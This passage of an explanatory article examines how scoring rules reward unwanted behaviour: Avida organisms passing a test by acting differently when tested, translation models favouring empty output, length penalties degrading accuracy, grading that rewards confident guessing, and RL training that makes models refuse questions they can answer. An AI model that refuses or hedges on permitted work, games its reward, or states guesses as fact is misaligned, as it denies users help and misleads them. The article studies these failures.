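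He therefore tried to block every mutation that made an organism replicate faster. Each time a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. It removed mutants that replicated faster than their parents and kept the rest.

Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that he had been using the same inputs in every test. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, but to replicate faster than their parents in the normal environment. The test had an upper limit but no lower one, so an organism that didn't replicate at all could pass. A lower limit would probably have spoiled the experiment, because it would have removed the harmful mutations that Ofria wanted to study.

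He next gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates still rose. Organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time, at random. One that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could replicate faster afterwards.

To see why this was worthwhile, suppose, with invented numbers, that performing the task all the time would give an organism 50 per cent more offspring per generation, so performing it half the time gives 25 per cent more. The test halves the organism's expected number of descendants, but only once, because exact copies don't have to take it again. After four generations, the organism can expect 0.5 × 1.25⁴, or about 1.2, times as many descendants as one that never performs the task.

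The successful fix tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed, during the run, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Replicating slowly in a separate test no longer helped an organism, because the rule now applied to its replication in the normal environment.

### Empty translations

Machine translation can favour an empty output even without a faulty test, because each extra word lowers the score. A neural translation model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next word, based on the original sentence and the translation so far. It also gives a probability to an end marker, which finishes the translation. The probability of the whole translation is the product of these probabilities, and software usually adds their logarithms instead:

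score = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_end

Every probability is below 1, so every logarithm is negative. Each word therefore adds a step penalty, small for a predictable word and large for a surprising one. The score has no separate reward for translating the whole sentence. An empty translation contains only the end marker, so it receives a single penalty.

*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) gives typical scores for a model that translates German into English. A human translation scored about −0.51 per word on average, and an empty one scored −9.41. The empty translation has a probability of only about 1 in 12,000, but a 20-word translation scores 20 × −0.51 = −10.2, which is lower still. At these averages, the empty translation scores higher than the full one once the full one reaches 19 words.

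In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found their main model's highest-scoring German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. There are too many possible translations to check them all, but adding a word always lowers the score, so their program could abandon a partial translation as soon as it scored below the best complete one found so far. The highest-scoring translation was empty for 51.8 per cent of the sentences, and for nearly all of those longer than 40 tokens. For a stronger model, the overall share was 25.8 per cent.

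An output can be the most probable one and still be rare. For example, a model might give an empty translation of a sentence a probability of 1 in 10,000 and each of 100,000 equally good translations a probability of just under 1 in 100,000. The empty translation is then about ten times as probable as any other single output, but picking outputs at random according to these probabilities would produce it only about once in 10,000 attempts.

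*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) supports this explanation. In a Chinese-to-English model, the empty translation was the most probable output for 57.7 per cent of 2,002 sentences. Longer sentences have more valid translations, so the probability is split among more of them. But the average probability of an empty translation hardly fell with length, from about 10 in 100,000 to 9 in 100,000.

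### Why weaker search gave better translations

Translation systems rarely returned empty outputs because they didn't search thoroughly. The usual method, beam search, builds several partial translations at once, word by word, and keeps only the best few at each step. With a beam of ten, at least ten first words will usually be more likely than an end marker with a probability of 1 in 12,000, so the search drops the empty translation at the first step, before the penalties for the other translations have built up.

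Stahlberg and Byrne compared the methods using BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. Beam search with a beam of ten missed the model's highest-scoring translation for 57.7 per cent of sentences, but it returned no empty outputs and had a BLEU score of 30.3. Exact search always found the highest-scoring translation but had a BLEU score of 2.1. The empty translation is case (a), so a better optimizer makes the results worse.

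Beam search can also return empty outputs when the beam is wide enough. When Shi and colleagues used a beam of 512, the German-to-English model returned nothing for 52.5 per cent of 200 test sentences. They traced this to two features of the training.

One cause is label smoothing, which trains the model to give the correct word a probability slightly below 1 so that it doesn't become overconfident. This lowers the score of every word in a good translation. Without label smoothing, the average penalty was 0.40 per word, and the share of empty outputs fell to 43.0 per cent.

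The other reason an empty translation can score highest is that every sentence in the training data ends with the same marker, whatever its length. Because this marker is so common, the model gives it some probability even at the first position, where it never occurs in training. Shi and colleagues replaced it with a separate marker for each sentence length. The score of an empty translation fell from −9.41 to −30.7, and only 2.5 per cent of outputs were empty.

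The outputs were still short, at 74 per cent of the length of the human translations. When Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to have more than a quarter as many words as the original, the exact search also often chose short translations, between 30 and 50 per cent of the original length. Banning empty outputs prevents the most obvious failure but doesn't remove the penalty on every word.

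### What length normalisation changes

Length normalisation divides the score by the number of words, so the search compares the average penalty per word instead of the total. In the German example, the 20-word translation now scores −0.51, while the empty one, which has only its end marker, scores −9.41 and is no longer competitive with translations of any length.

But averaging the score per word can reward padding. Suppose a 10-word translation has a penalty of 0.5 per word, and the search adds five predictable words with penalties of 0.2 each. The average score improves from −0.5 to −0.4, even if the extra words add nothing to the translation.

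Stahlberg and Byrne tested normalisation on about half of their sentences, because the exact search was too slow for the rest:

| Search | BLEU | Length compared with human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, no normalisation | 27.2 | 74% |
| Exact, with normalisation | 36.4 | 103% |
| Beam of ten, no normalisation | 37.0 | 100% |
| Exact, limited to the human translation's length | 37.9 | 101% |

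Normalisation corrected the length, but the exact search still did slightly worse than an ordinary beam search. When the search was limited to translations of the same length as the human version, which a translation system wouldn't know in practice, the best-scoring ones were better than those from beam search. The score therefore works reasonably well for comparing translations of equal length, and most of the problem comes from comparing translations of different lengths.

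Another common repair adds a fixed bonus for each word, much like the survival bonus in earlier sections. A bonus of 0.1 raises the 20-word translation's score to −8.2, above the empty one's, but a 40-word translation still scores lower than the empty one, at −16.4. With a bonus above 0.51, the average word would raise the score, so adding words could increase it indefinitely. Stahlberg and Byrne note that designers often have to retune both kinds of repair when the beam size changes.

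### Penalties for long reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which is slow and expensive, so designers sometimes add a step penalty that subtracts a small amount from the reward for each token.

In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this as a comparison for their own method. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.005 per token in either case. The table shows the results on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and on the harder GSM-Hard. The average rewards are calculated from accuracy and length, and exclude a separate penalty for moving too far from the original model.

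| Training steps | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens | Average reward | GSM-Hard accuracy | Tokens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.15 | 15.3% | 97.3 | −0.33 |
| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.18 | 12.2% | 59.7 | −0.18 |
| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.21 | 8.1% | 39.5 | −0.12 |

The reward rose on both sets while the model got worse at mathematics. On GSM8K, cutting 49 tokens reduced penalties by 0.245, and the lost accuracy lowered the reward by only 0.183.

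An empty answer would score 0, which is worse than the model's average on GSM8K but better than its average on GSM-Hard, even after training. With this penalty, a 100-token answer scores better on average than an empty one only if it has more than a 50 per cent chance of being correct. Returning nothing on every GSM-Hard problem would be case (b) for this model, the better choice only at its present skill, because a model that solved them all in 97 tokens would average about 0.51. A short refusal would score nearly as well as an empty answer. The model was still writing answers after 50 steps, and a single run of a small model can't show whether longer training would have made it stop.

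One fix is to apply the penalty only to correct answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which a correct answer of n tokens earns 1 − γn and a wrong answer earns 0, where γ is now the penalty per token. An attempt then scores below an empty answer only if it is correct and longer than 1/γ tokens, which is 200 tokens at a penalty of 0.005. If correct answers are about as long as the average answer, the original model would earn 0.33 on GSM8K under this rule and the shortened one 0.30, so the reward would no longer favour the less accurate model.

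This doesn't solve the problem completely. *Think Dense, Not Long* warns that simply combining a length penalty with a reward for correctness often makes models less accurate, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the question. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes methods that adjust the penalty as accuracy changes or switch it off when accuracy drops. Another method limits the extra reward for short correct answers to prevent a "length collapse" early in training.

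How much reasoning a model can safely cut depends on its skill. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) suggests that a model with 7 billion parameters could still answer GSM8K problems correctly after losing 90 per cent of its reasoning, because the problems were too easy for it. But accuracy falls sharply once answers become shorter than a model needs, so a penalty that removes only unnecessary text from a strong model can remove essential steps from a weaker one.

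## When does refusing or hedging score better than answering?

Refusing can score better than answering even without a length penalty. Under the three-way reward (+1 if right, −λ if wrong, 0 for refusing), refusing has the higher expected score when the chance of being wrong exceeds 1/(1+λ).

### Chow's rule

If a model would answer a question correctly with probability p, its expected score for answering is

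p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

This is higher than 0, the score for abstaining, only when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

Che and colleagues call the right-hand side Chow's threshold, after a 1970 paper by Chow. The threshold is 0.5 at λ = 1 and rises to about 0.82 at λ = 4.5, because it then takes nine correct answers to offset two wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly 70 per cent of the time and the other half only 10 per cent of the time. At λ = 1, an answer is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in the easy half and 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 in the hard half. Answering everything therefore averages −0.2, refusing everything scores 0, and answering only the easy half averages 0.2. Other penalties give different results:

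| λ | Answer everything | Answer the easy half | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.80 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 4.5 | −2.30 | −0.33 | 0 |

When λ is between about 0.67 and 2.33, refusing everything beats answering everything, but answering only the easy half beats both. A model that starts by answering everything can raise its score by switching to refusing everything, and the next section explains how training can leave it stuck there. Above 2.33, refusing everything is the best this model can do. This is case (b), because a model that knew more would still score higher by answering.

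Answering selectively also requires the model to tell easy questions from hard ones. Suppose it classifies each question correctly with probability s. Its success rate on the questions it labels easy is then 0.7s + 0.1(1 − s), which is above 0.5 only if s is above two-thirds. At λ = 1, a model that classifies questions correctly 60 per cent of the time should therefore refuse every question, even though it could answer most of the easy ones correctly.

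Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *TIAR* that a fixed score of 0 for abstaining treats all questions as equally difficult. They derive a variable score of 1 − 2p, which rewards abstaining on questions the model usually gets wrong and penalises it on questions the model usually gets right. At λ = 1 the threshold stays at p = 0.5, because an answer is worth 2p − 1, which is greater than 1 − 2p exactly when p is above 0.5. But the variable score doubles the difference between a good decision and a bad one. In the example, the selective policy would now average 0.6, but refusing everything would average 0.2 and still beat answering everything.

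### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

If there is no penalty for wrong answers, λ is 0 and so is Chow's threshold. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 attempts, then scores higher on average than "I don't know".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that right-or-wrong tests are a major reason language models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. They compare two models with the same knowledge, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The model that guesses scores higher on any right-or-wrong test, so developers who compete on such tests have a reason to prefer it.

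Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood. The survey shows that the incentive to guess is widespread, but it doesn't measure how much of the false confidence comes from that incentive. Kalai and colleagues also trace some errors to an earlier stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text.

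Their remedy is to choose a confidence target t and state it in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, and a wrong answer costs

λ = t/(1 − t)

This formula is Chow's rule solved for the penalty. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For a target of 0.75, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, a model would score best by answering once its confidence reaches 67 per cent, which is below the stated target.

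Several national exams have penalised wrong answers in this way, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want to add the targets to established benchmarks, because a separate test of honesty would have little influence while the main rankings still reward guessing. They also want the target stated openly. If it is hidden, a model that often declines to answer and one that usually guesses can each rank first, depending on the penalty the examiner chooses.

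In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained versions of a small model on competition mathematics with different penalties (λ) for wrong answers. The version trained without a penalty answered almost everything and got 88.6 per cent right and 11.4 per cent wrong. The version trained with λ = 10 abstained on 34 per cent and got about 63 per cent right and 2.75 per cent wrong. It gave up about three correct answers for every error it avoided, so it outscores the version trained without a penalty only when the penalty in the test is above about 3.

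Stating the penalty may not be enough to change how an existing model behaves. Mohamadi and colleagues also told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and allowed them to abstain. The questions covered school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained less than 1 per cent of the time and got more than 10 per cent of answers wrong, and these figures hardly changed as the penalty rose. A model that always answers and is right 90 per cent of the time scores an average of 0.4 per question at a penalty of 5, but −1.6 at 25 and −9.1 at 100, so at the two higher penalties it would do far better to refuse every question.

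Mohamadi and colleagues blame training that rewarded any answer over no answer. Their result means that a model trained to guess is unlikely to follow Chow's rule just because a sentence is added to its instructions. This doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues, who expect the new scoring to work by changing what developers train for.

### A benchmark where silence would have come fourth

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a benchmark that uses the three-way reward with λ = 1. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The benchmark launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer, but they don't set a numerical target. The score is

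100 × (correct answers − wrong answers)/all questions

At launch in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above 0, so a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the score, but add that no real model came close to refusing everything. The lowest share of questions attempted by any model was 42 per cent, and the next lowest was 65 per cent.

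The number of models with positive scores can change within a few weeks. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that four of 40 models scored above zero soon after the benchmark's launch, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points. It answered 53 per cent of the questions correctly, far more than any earlier model, but rarely declined to answer the rest.

By late 2026, the best models scored well above zero. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. These scores can't be compared directly with those from 2025, because v1.1 removed questions that had become too easy. But that change lowered most models' scores, so it can't explain the large improvement at the top.

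The table shows how models reached their scores. The scores of 4.8, 13, 54 and 46 are published totals. The other scores, all the shares of wrong answers and Gemini 4 Carbon's share of correct answers are calculated from rounded accuracy and error figures.

| Model | Version | Correct | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | Original | 39% | 39% | about 0 |
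| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39% | 49% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original | 16% | 22% | about −6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 53% | 41% | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 |

If a model declined exactly the questions it would get wrong, its score would equal its percentage of correct answers. GPT-5 could have scored 39 that way. Refusing everything would have scored far less than that, but still more than the model's actual answers did, as in the example with easy and hard questions.

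The choice of λ = 1 also affects the ranking. Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but makes more than four times as many errors. If the penalty λ were below about 0.5, Claude Fable 5.1 would rank higher.

### Scores that count only errors

AA-Omniscience also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get fully right. The model either refused the rest of those questions or answered them partly correctly. A model that always refuses has a rate of 0 per cent, the best possible.

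In August 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 per cent. On questions it couldn't answer correctly, the model almost always declined or gave a partial answer. That may be useful, but the rate doesn't show how many questions it could answer.

Artificial Analysis' general ranking of models gives up to 10 points out of 100 for accuracy on this benchmark and up to 5 for 1 minus the hallucination rate, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model that refuses every question would get none of the 10 points for accuracy and all 5 for not hallucinating. A model that always answers, and is never partly correct, gets none of those 5, so it needs more than 50 per cent accuracy to beat the model that refuses.

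With this combination, the confidence at which an answer pays off depends on the model's record. If A is its accuracy and H its hallucination rate, answering one more question raises the total when

p > 1/(3 − 2A − H)

A model with 20 per cent accuracy and a 20 per cent hallucination rate should answer when it is more than 42 per cent confident. With 60 per cent accuracy and the same hallucination rate, it should answer only when it is more than 63 per cent confident. A more accurate model misses fewer questions, so each extra error raises its hallucination rate by more. Refusing every question would still be a poor way to improve a model's ranking, because the other 85 points come from tests that require work.

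### Refusing for safety

A model can also refuse a question it could answer correctly, because the request may be harmful. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for helping with a harmless request, subtracts 20 for helping with a harmful one, and gives 0 for refusing. If the request is harmless with probability q, the expected score for helping is q − 20(1 − q), so refusing scores better when q is below 20/21, or about 95 per cent.

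This has the same form as Chow's rule, but the probability now concerns the user's purpose. Learning more chemistry makes a model's answers about chemistry more reliable, but it doesn't reveal why someone is asking. Under this reward, a model that is 90 per cent sure a request is innocent scores better by refusing it, so nine in ten of the requests it refuses at that level of confidence are innocent.

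If the score measures only harmlessness and gives no credit for help, refusing is never worse than answering. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes this problem in one of the company's earlier assistants, which was trained on people's judgements of which replies were more helpful or less harmful. The assistant often gave evasive answers to sensitive questions because the raters had rewarded evasiveness in response to harmful requests. After one objectionable question, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

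The team then aimed for an assistant that would still decline harmful requests but explain its objections. They also told raters to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. This instruction favors the more useful of two safe replies, which training hadn't done before, without lowering the penalty for helping with something dangerous.

A safety test made up only of harmful requests has the same weakness as a reward for harmlessness, since a model that refuses everything gets full marks. Adding harmless requests that look suspicious, such as how to kill a stuck process on a computer, exposes such a model. It helps to report results for harmful and harmless requests separately, as with the possible and impossible requests in τ-bench.

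Another approach is to give inaction no credit. AutomationBench-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs, tests agents on tasks in business software. Each task has objectives and guardrails. An agent that breaks a guardrail scores 0 on the task, and otherwise its score is the share of objectives it achieves. An agent that does nothing breaks no guardrails but achieves no objectives, so it also scores 0.

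This removes the reward for refusing, but it encourages risk-taking. An agent that has achieved nothing loses nothing by trying an action that might break a guardrail, just as a model loses nothing by guessing under right-or-wrong grading. Discouraging such risks would require scoring a violation below doing nothing, which would again make refusal attractive to an agent that isn't sure what it is allowed to do.

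### Hedging

A model can hedge by giving a vaguer or shorter answer than the user asked for. One question in AA-Omniscience asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partly correct and scores 0, the same as a refusal.

Suppose a model is certain that the value rounds to 25 but only 30 per cent sure of the decimal. Guessing the decimal scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so the rounded answer, which scores 0, is better. But refusing also scores 0, even though the user learns more from "about 25" than from "I don't know".

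Partial credit would fix this, but it can also encourage a model to withhold details that it probably knows. If the rounded answer earned 0.5, giving the exact value would be better only when its expected score, 2p − 1, is above 0.5, which means the model must be more than 75 per cent sure. A model that was 70 per cent sure would do better to stay vague. Right-or-wrong grading encourages models to be specific instead. Kalai and colleagues give the example of answering "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn", since only a specific date can earn the point.

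Longer answers bring a different problem, because each extra claim is another chance to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues treat a biography as an error if it contains any falsehood, although they add that it would be natural to consider how many errors there are. The next table compares three scoring rules for an answer in which each claim has an independent 95 per cent chance of being true:

| Scoring rule | 1 claim | 5 claims | 20 claims |
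|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if every claim is true, otherwise −1 | 0.90 | 0.55 | −0.28 |
| Share of claims that are true | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| +1 for each true claim, −1 for each false one | 0.90 | 4.50 | 18.00 |

The first rule favours the shortest possible answer. Beyond 13 claims, even a refusal would score higher.

The second rule looks neutral in this example only because all the claims are equally certain. In practice, some claims are more certain than others, and dropping any claim less certain than the average raises the expected share of true claims. A model that keeps doing this ends up with only its safest claim, such as that the subject of the biography was a person. A reward for factual accuracy can therefore produce short or empty answers without making the model more knowledgeable.

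The third rule applies Chow's rule to each claim, so the model raises its expected score by including any claim to which it assigns a probability above one half. Adding obvious facts that nobody asked for also raises the score, much as a bonus for each word can lengthen a translation. A designer who wants an informative biography has to score relevance and detail as well as truth.

Hedging can be an honest expression of uncertainty rather than an attempt to avoid a penalty. Someone who knows only that a birthday falls in autumn should say so. Kalai and colleagues treat leaving out doubtful details and asking the user a question as legitimate ways to show uncertainty, and warn that always stating a probability can sound unnatural. The wording alone can't show whether a vague answer is honest, because that depends on what information the model has.

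### When a refusal is the intended answer

Some questions have no good answer for a model to give. Pan and colleagues use AbstentionBench, which covers six kinds:

- questions whose answer nobody knows
- questions where the user's intention is unclear
- questions that leave out necessary context
- questions that depend on information that has gone out of date
- questions based on a false premise
- questions that ask for a subjective opinion

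On such questions, declining to give a direct answer is part of the task. The three-way reward would give 0 points for declining, so a test of this skill has to give credit for it.

AbstentionBench's main measure is F1, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines) and precision (the share of its refusals that were justified). The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two, but a model that refuses everything can still score fairly well. If 40 per cent of the questions are unanswerable, such a model has a recall of 100 per cent, a precision of 40 per cent and an F1 of 57 per cent. A model that never refuses wrongly but declines only 40 per cent of the unanswerable questions gets the same F1.

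The benchmark also reports accuracy on questions that have an answer, which separates these two models. Pan and colleagues trained a version of Llama to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer. On one dataset, its accuracy was 69.6 per cent, compared with more than 87 per cent for models trained by other methods. It caught many of the unanswerable questions but also refused many answerable ones. Each result comes from a single training run and an automatic judge that agrees with people about 82 per cent of the time, so small differences in the study mean little, but this gap of more than 17 percentage points is large.

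Refusing can also be right when a question has an answer but a mistake would be serious. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, which puts the threshold at 99 per cent. In programming, a wrong attempt may do little harm if tests catch it before anyone uses the code.

The right threshold also depends on what happens after a refusal, which adds only a little time if another model then tries the question. When a cautious model declined a question, Mohamadi and colleagues passed it to a version trained with a smaller penalty, and so on down to one that almost always answered. On the mathematics problems, this chain reached 90 per cent accuracy with an average of 1.58 attempts per question.

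If nobody else can help, a refusal has a cost that the three-way reward leaves out. When refusing is worth a instead of 0, the model should answer if

p > (λ + a)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 100, counting a refusal as a 2-point harm to the patient lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 99 per cent to 97 per cent. A model that is 98 per cent sure of a diagnosis should then give it, although under the usual reward it would score higher by refusing.

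## Why can training make a model refuse questions it can answer?

The model from the previous section gets its easy questions right 70 per cent of the time and its hard ones 10 per cent of the time. At λ = 1, it scores best by answering the easy half and refusing the rest, but training may not teach it to do this. Reinforcement learning changes a model in small steps. If most of the early steps favour refusing, the model can stop answering easy questions too, and it then produces hardly any correct answers for training to reward.

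### How training compares answers

Many of these models learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a version of the group comparison described in the first section. How strongly training favours or discourages a response depends on its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average)/group standard deviation

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a question. Six are wrong and score −1, and two say "I don't know" and score 0. The average score is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each abstention therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

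Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the penalty. If each wrong answer cost 10 points, or only 0.01, the advantages in this group would still be +1.73 and −0.58. Here are the advantages for this group and two others at λ = 1:

| Group of eight responses | Correct answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 correct, 5 wrong, 2 abstentions | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
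| 5 correct, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

Abstaining has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones, even if the group contains a correct answer. Under a right-or-wrong reward, all eight responses in the first group would score 0, so the group would have no effect on the model.

It makes sense for a model to refuse a question it usually gets wrong. But each training update changes parts of the model that it also uses for other questions.

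### The abstention trap

Before designing their training method, KARL, Gao and colleagues studied this problem by training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions. They sorted the groups of responses by what they contained. Among the groups that mixed abstentions with answers, the most common kind had no correct answers. Early training therefore mostly taught the models to abstain.

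In a run with a batch size of 64, the model trained with the three-way reward soon refused every question. Every response in every group then scored 0, so learning stopped. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". Accuracy also dropped early in training with batch sizes of 128 and 256, but less severely.

The models in their main comparison still answered some questions. The last column of this table is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the three-way score at λ = 1:

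| Model and training | Correct | Abstains | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no extra training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Llama, right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| Llama, three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |
| Qwen, no extra training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen, right-or-wrong reward | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% | −26.0 |
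| Qwen, three-way reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2.1 |

After training with a right-or-wrong reward, Llama answered 56.3 per cent of the questions correctly. With the three-way reward, it answered only 34.9 per cent correctly, fewer than before training, and abstained on 53.6 per cent.

Both models scored higher with the three-way reward than with the right-or-wrong reward, even though this much refusing looks like a failure. Qwen even scored higher with the plain three-way reward than with KARL. Much of this refusing is therefore case (b), the better choice for a model that is often wrong. Llama also shows some of case (c), where learning stops short of a better policy, since KARL found one with more correct answers and a higher score.

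Refusals also increased on other tasks. Three-way training used only factual questions, but it raised Llama's abstention rate on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning problems, from 2.1 to 28.1 per cent and lowered its accuracy from 64.3 to 53.4 per cent.

### Why the push to answer fades

Che and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which applies even if the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They treat the decision to answer as a switch. For each question, the model computes a number v and answers with probability

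σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ)

The model answers 88 per cent of the time at v = 2, half the time at v = 0, and about once in 22,000 attempts at v = −10. The curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. Its slope, σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), is 0.25 at v = 0 but 0.00005 at v = −10.

Training adjusts v in the direction that raises the expected score. As in the previous section, an answer that is correct with probability q scores m = (1 + λ)q − λ on average. The slope is how fast the answer rate changes with v, so the expected score changes with v at a rate of slope × m.

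Designers usually add an anchor, a penalty for moving away from the original model. It measures the difference between the two models' output probabilities with a quantity called KL divergence. Many people expect the anchor to prevent a collapse, since a model that refuses everything is very different from one that answers nearly everything. But Che and colleagues show that the same slope multiplies the anchor's force:

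total push on v = slope × [m − β(v − v₀)]

Here v₀ is the original value of v, and β sets the strength of the anchor. The next table shows both forces for an easy question with q = 0.7, λ = 1, β = 0.01 and v₀ = 2. A positive number means the force pushes the model towards answering.

| Answer rate | Push from the reward | Push from the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.042 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.005 |
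| 0.7% | 0.0027 | 0.0005 |
| 0.005% | 0.00002 | 0.000005 |

Both forces still point the right way near total refusal, but they are too weak to move the model at a useful speed.

The anchor weakens because this form of KL divergence weights each kind of output by how often the current model produces it. A model that never answers therefore receives only a small penalty for having lost its answers. If the original model answered 88 per cent of the time, the penalty for refusing everything is β × ln(1/0.12), or about 0.02 points at β = 0.01. In the example with easy and hard questions, refusing everything gains about 0.18 points over the original model, far more than the penalty.

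Reversing the KL divergence, which standard training doesn't do, would weight each output by how often the original model produced it. The penalty for never answering would then be infinite, so the answer rate couldn't fall to zero.

### What a collapse requires

The fading forces explain why a model stays silent, but not why it stops answering easy questions in the first place, since the reward for those questions favours answering. Che and colleagues prove that a collapse in their model needs three conditions:

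- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The questions share the part of the model that decides whether to answer, and the signal that separates easy questions from hard ones has a limited range.
- Refusing is an action that the model can take during training.

In the example at λ = 1, answering a hard question loses twice as much as answering an easy one gains, so a setting that affects both kinds will move towards refusing. The model could later learn to raise v only for easy questions, but by then it hardly ever answers, so the slope is tiny for every question and this learning is extremely slow.

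Removing any one condition prevents the collapse. If every question had its own v, the easy questions would move towards answering and the hard ones towards refusing. If the average reward were higher for answering than for refusing, the shared v would move towards answering. If the model always had to answer, training couldn't move it towards refusing.

The collapse slows as it proceeds. In ordinary policy-gradient training, the average loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, so each halving of the loss takes about twice as long as the previous one. The model can eventually escape the collapse, but the time this takes grows exponentially with how far the signal for easy questions has to rise.

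Group normalisation causes another problem once answers become rare. Suppose a group contains seven refusals and one answer. The answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of the penalty λ. The effective penalty is therefore 1, and training favours answering any question that the model gets right more than half the time. Under Chow's rule with λ = 4.5, the model should answer only when it is at least 82 per cent confident. Training also encourages answers at between 50 and 82 per cent confidence, which the penalty was meant to discourage.

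A common way to save computation is to discard groups in which every response has the same reward and sample new ones. This doesn't repair a collapse. If a model answers once in 800 attempts, about one in a hundred groups of eight contains an answer, so the algorithm has to generate about a hundred times as many responses for each update. Che and colleagues prove that the average effect of the reward per response stays the same.

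### A model that refused what it knew

Che and colleagues tested their theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with short factual questions. They trained it on a mix of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong, in proportions that made answering everything lose points on average. The model's first token had to be one of two markers, one that began an answer and one that refused and ended the response, so the team could read the exact probability of answering. Their algorithm compared rewards with an average but didn't divide by the standard deviation, so normalisation couldn't have caused a collapse.

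They then tested the model on 500 questions of the kind it usually got right, which it hadn't seen in training. In all three runs, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000.

When the team forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time, so it had not lost the ability to answer correctly. They drew 256 forced answers per question and could be confident that the model's accuracy was above Chow's threshold on at least 432 of the 500 questions.

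A control used the same questions, anchor and random numbers, but left out rewards from questions the model usually got wrong. The median probability of answering stayed at 1.000 in all three runs. This is strong evidence that losses on hard questions made the model stop answering easy ones.

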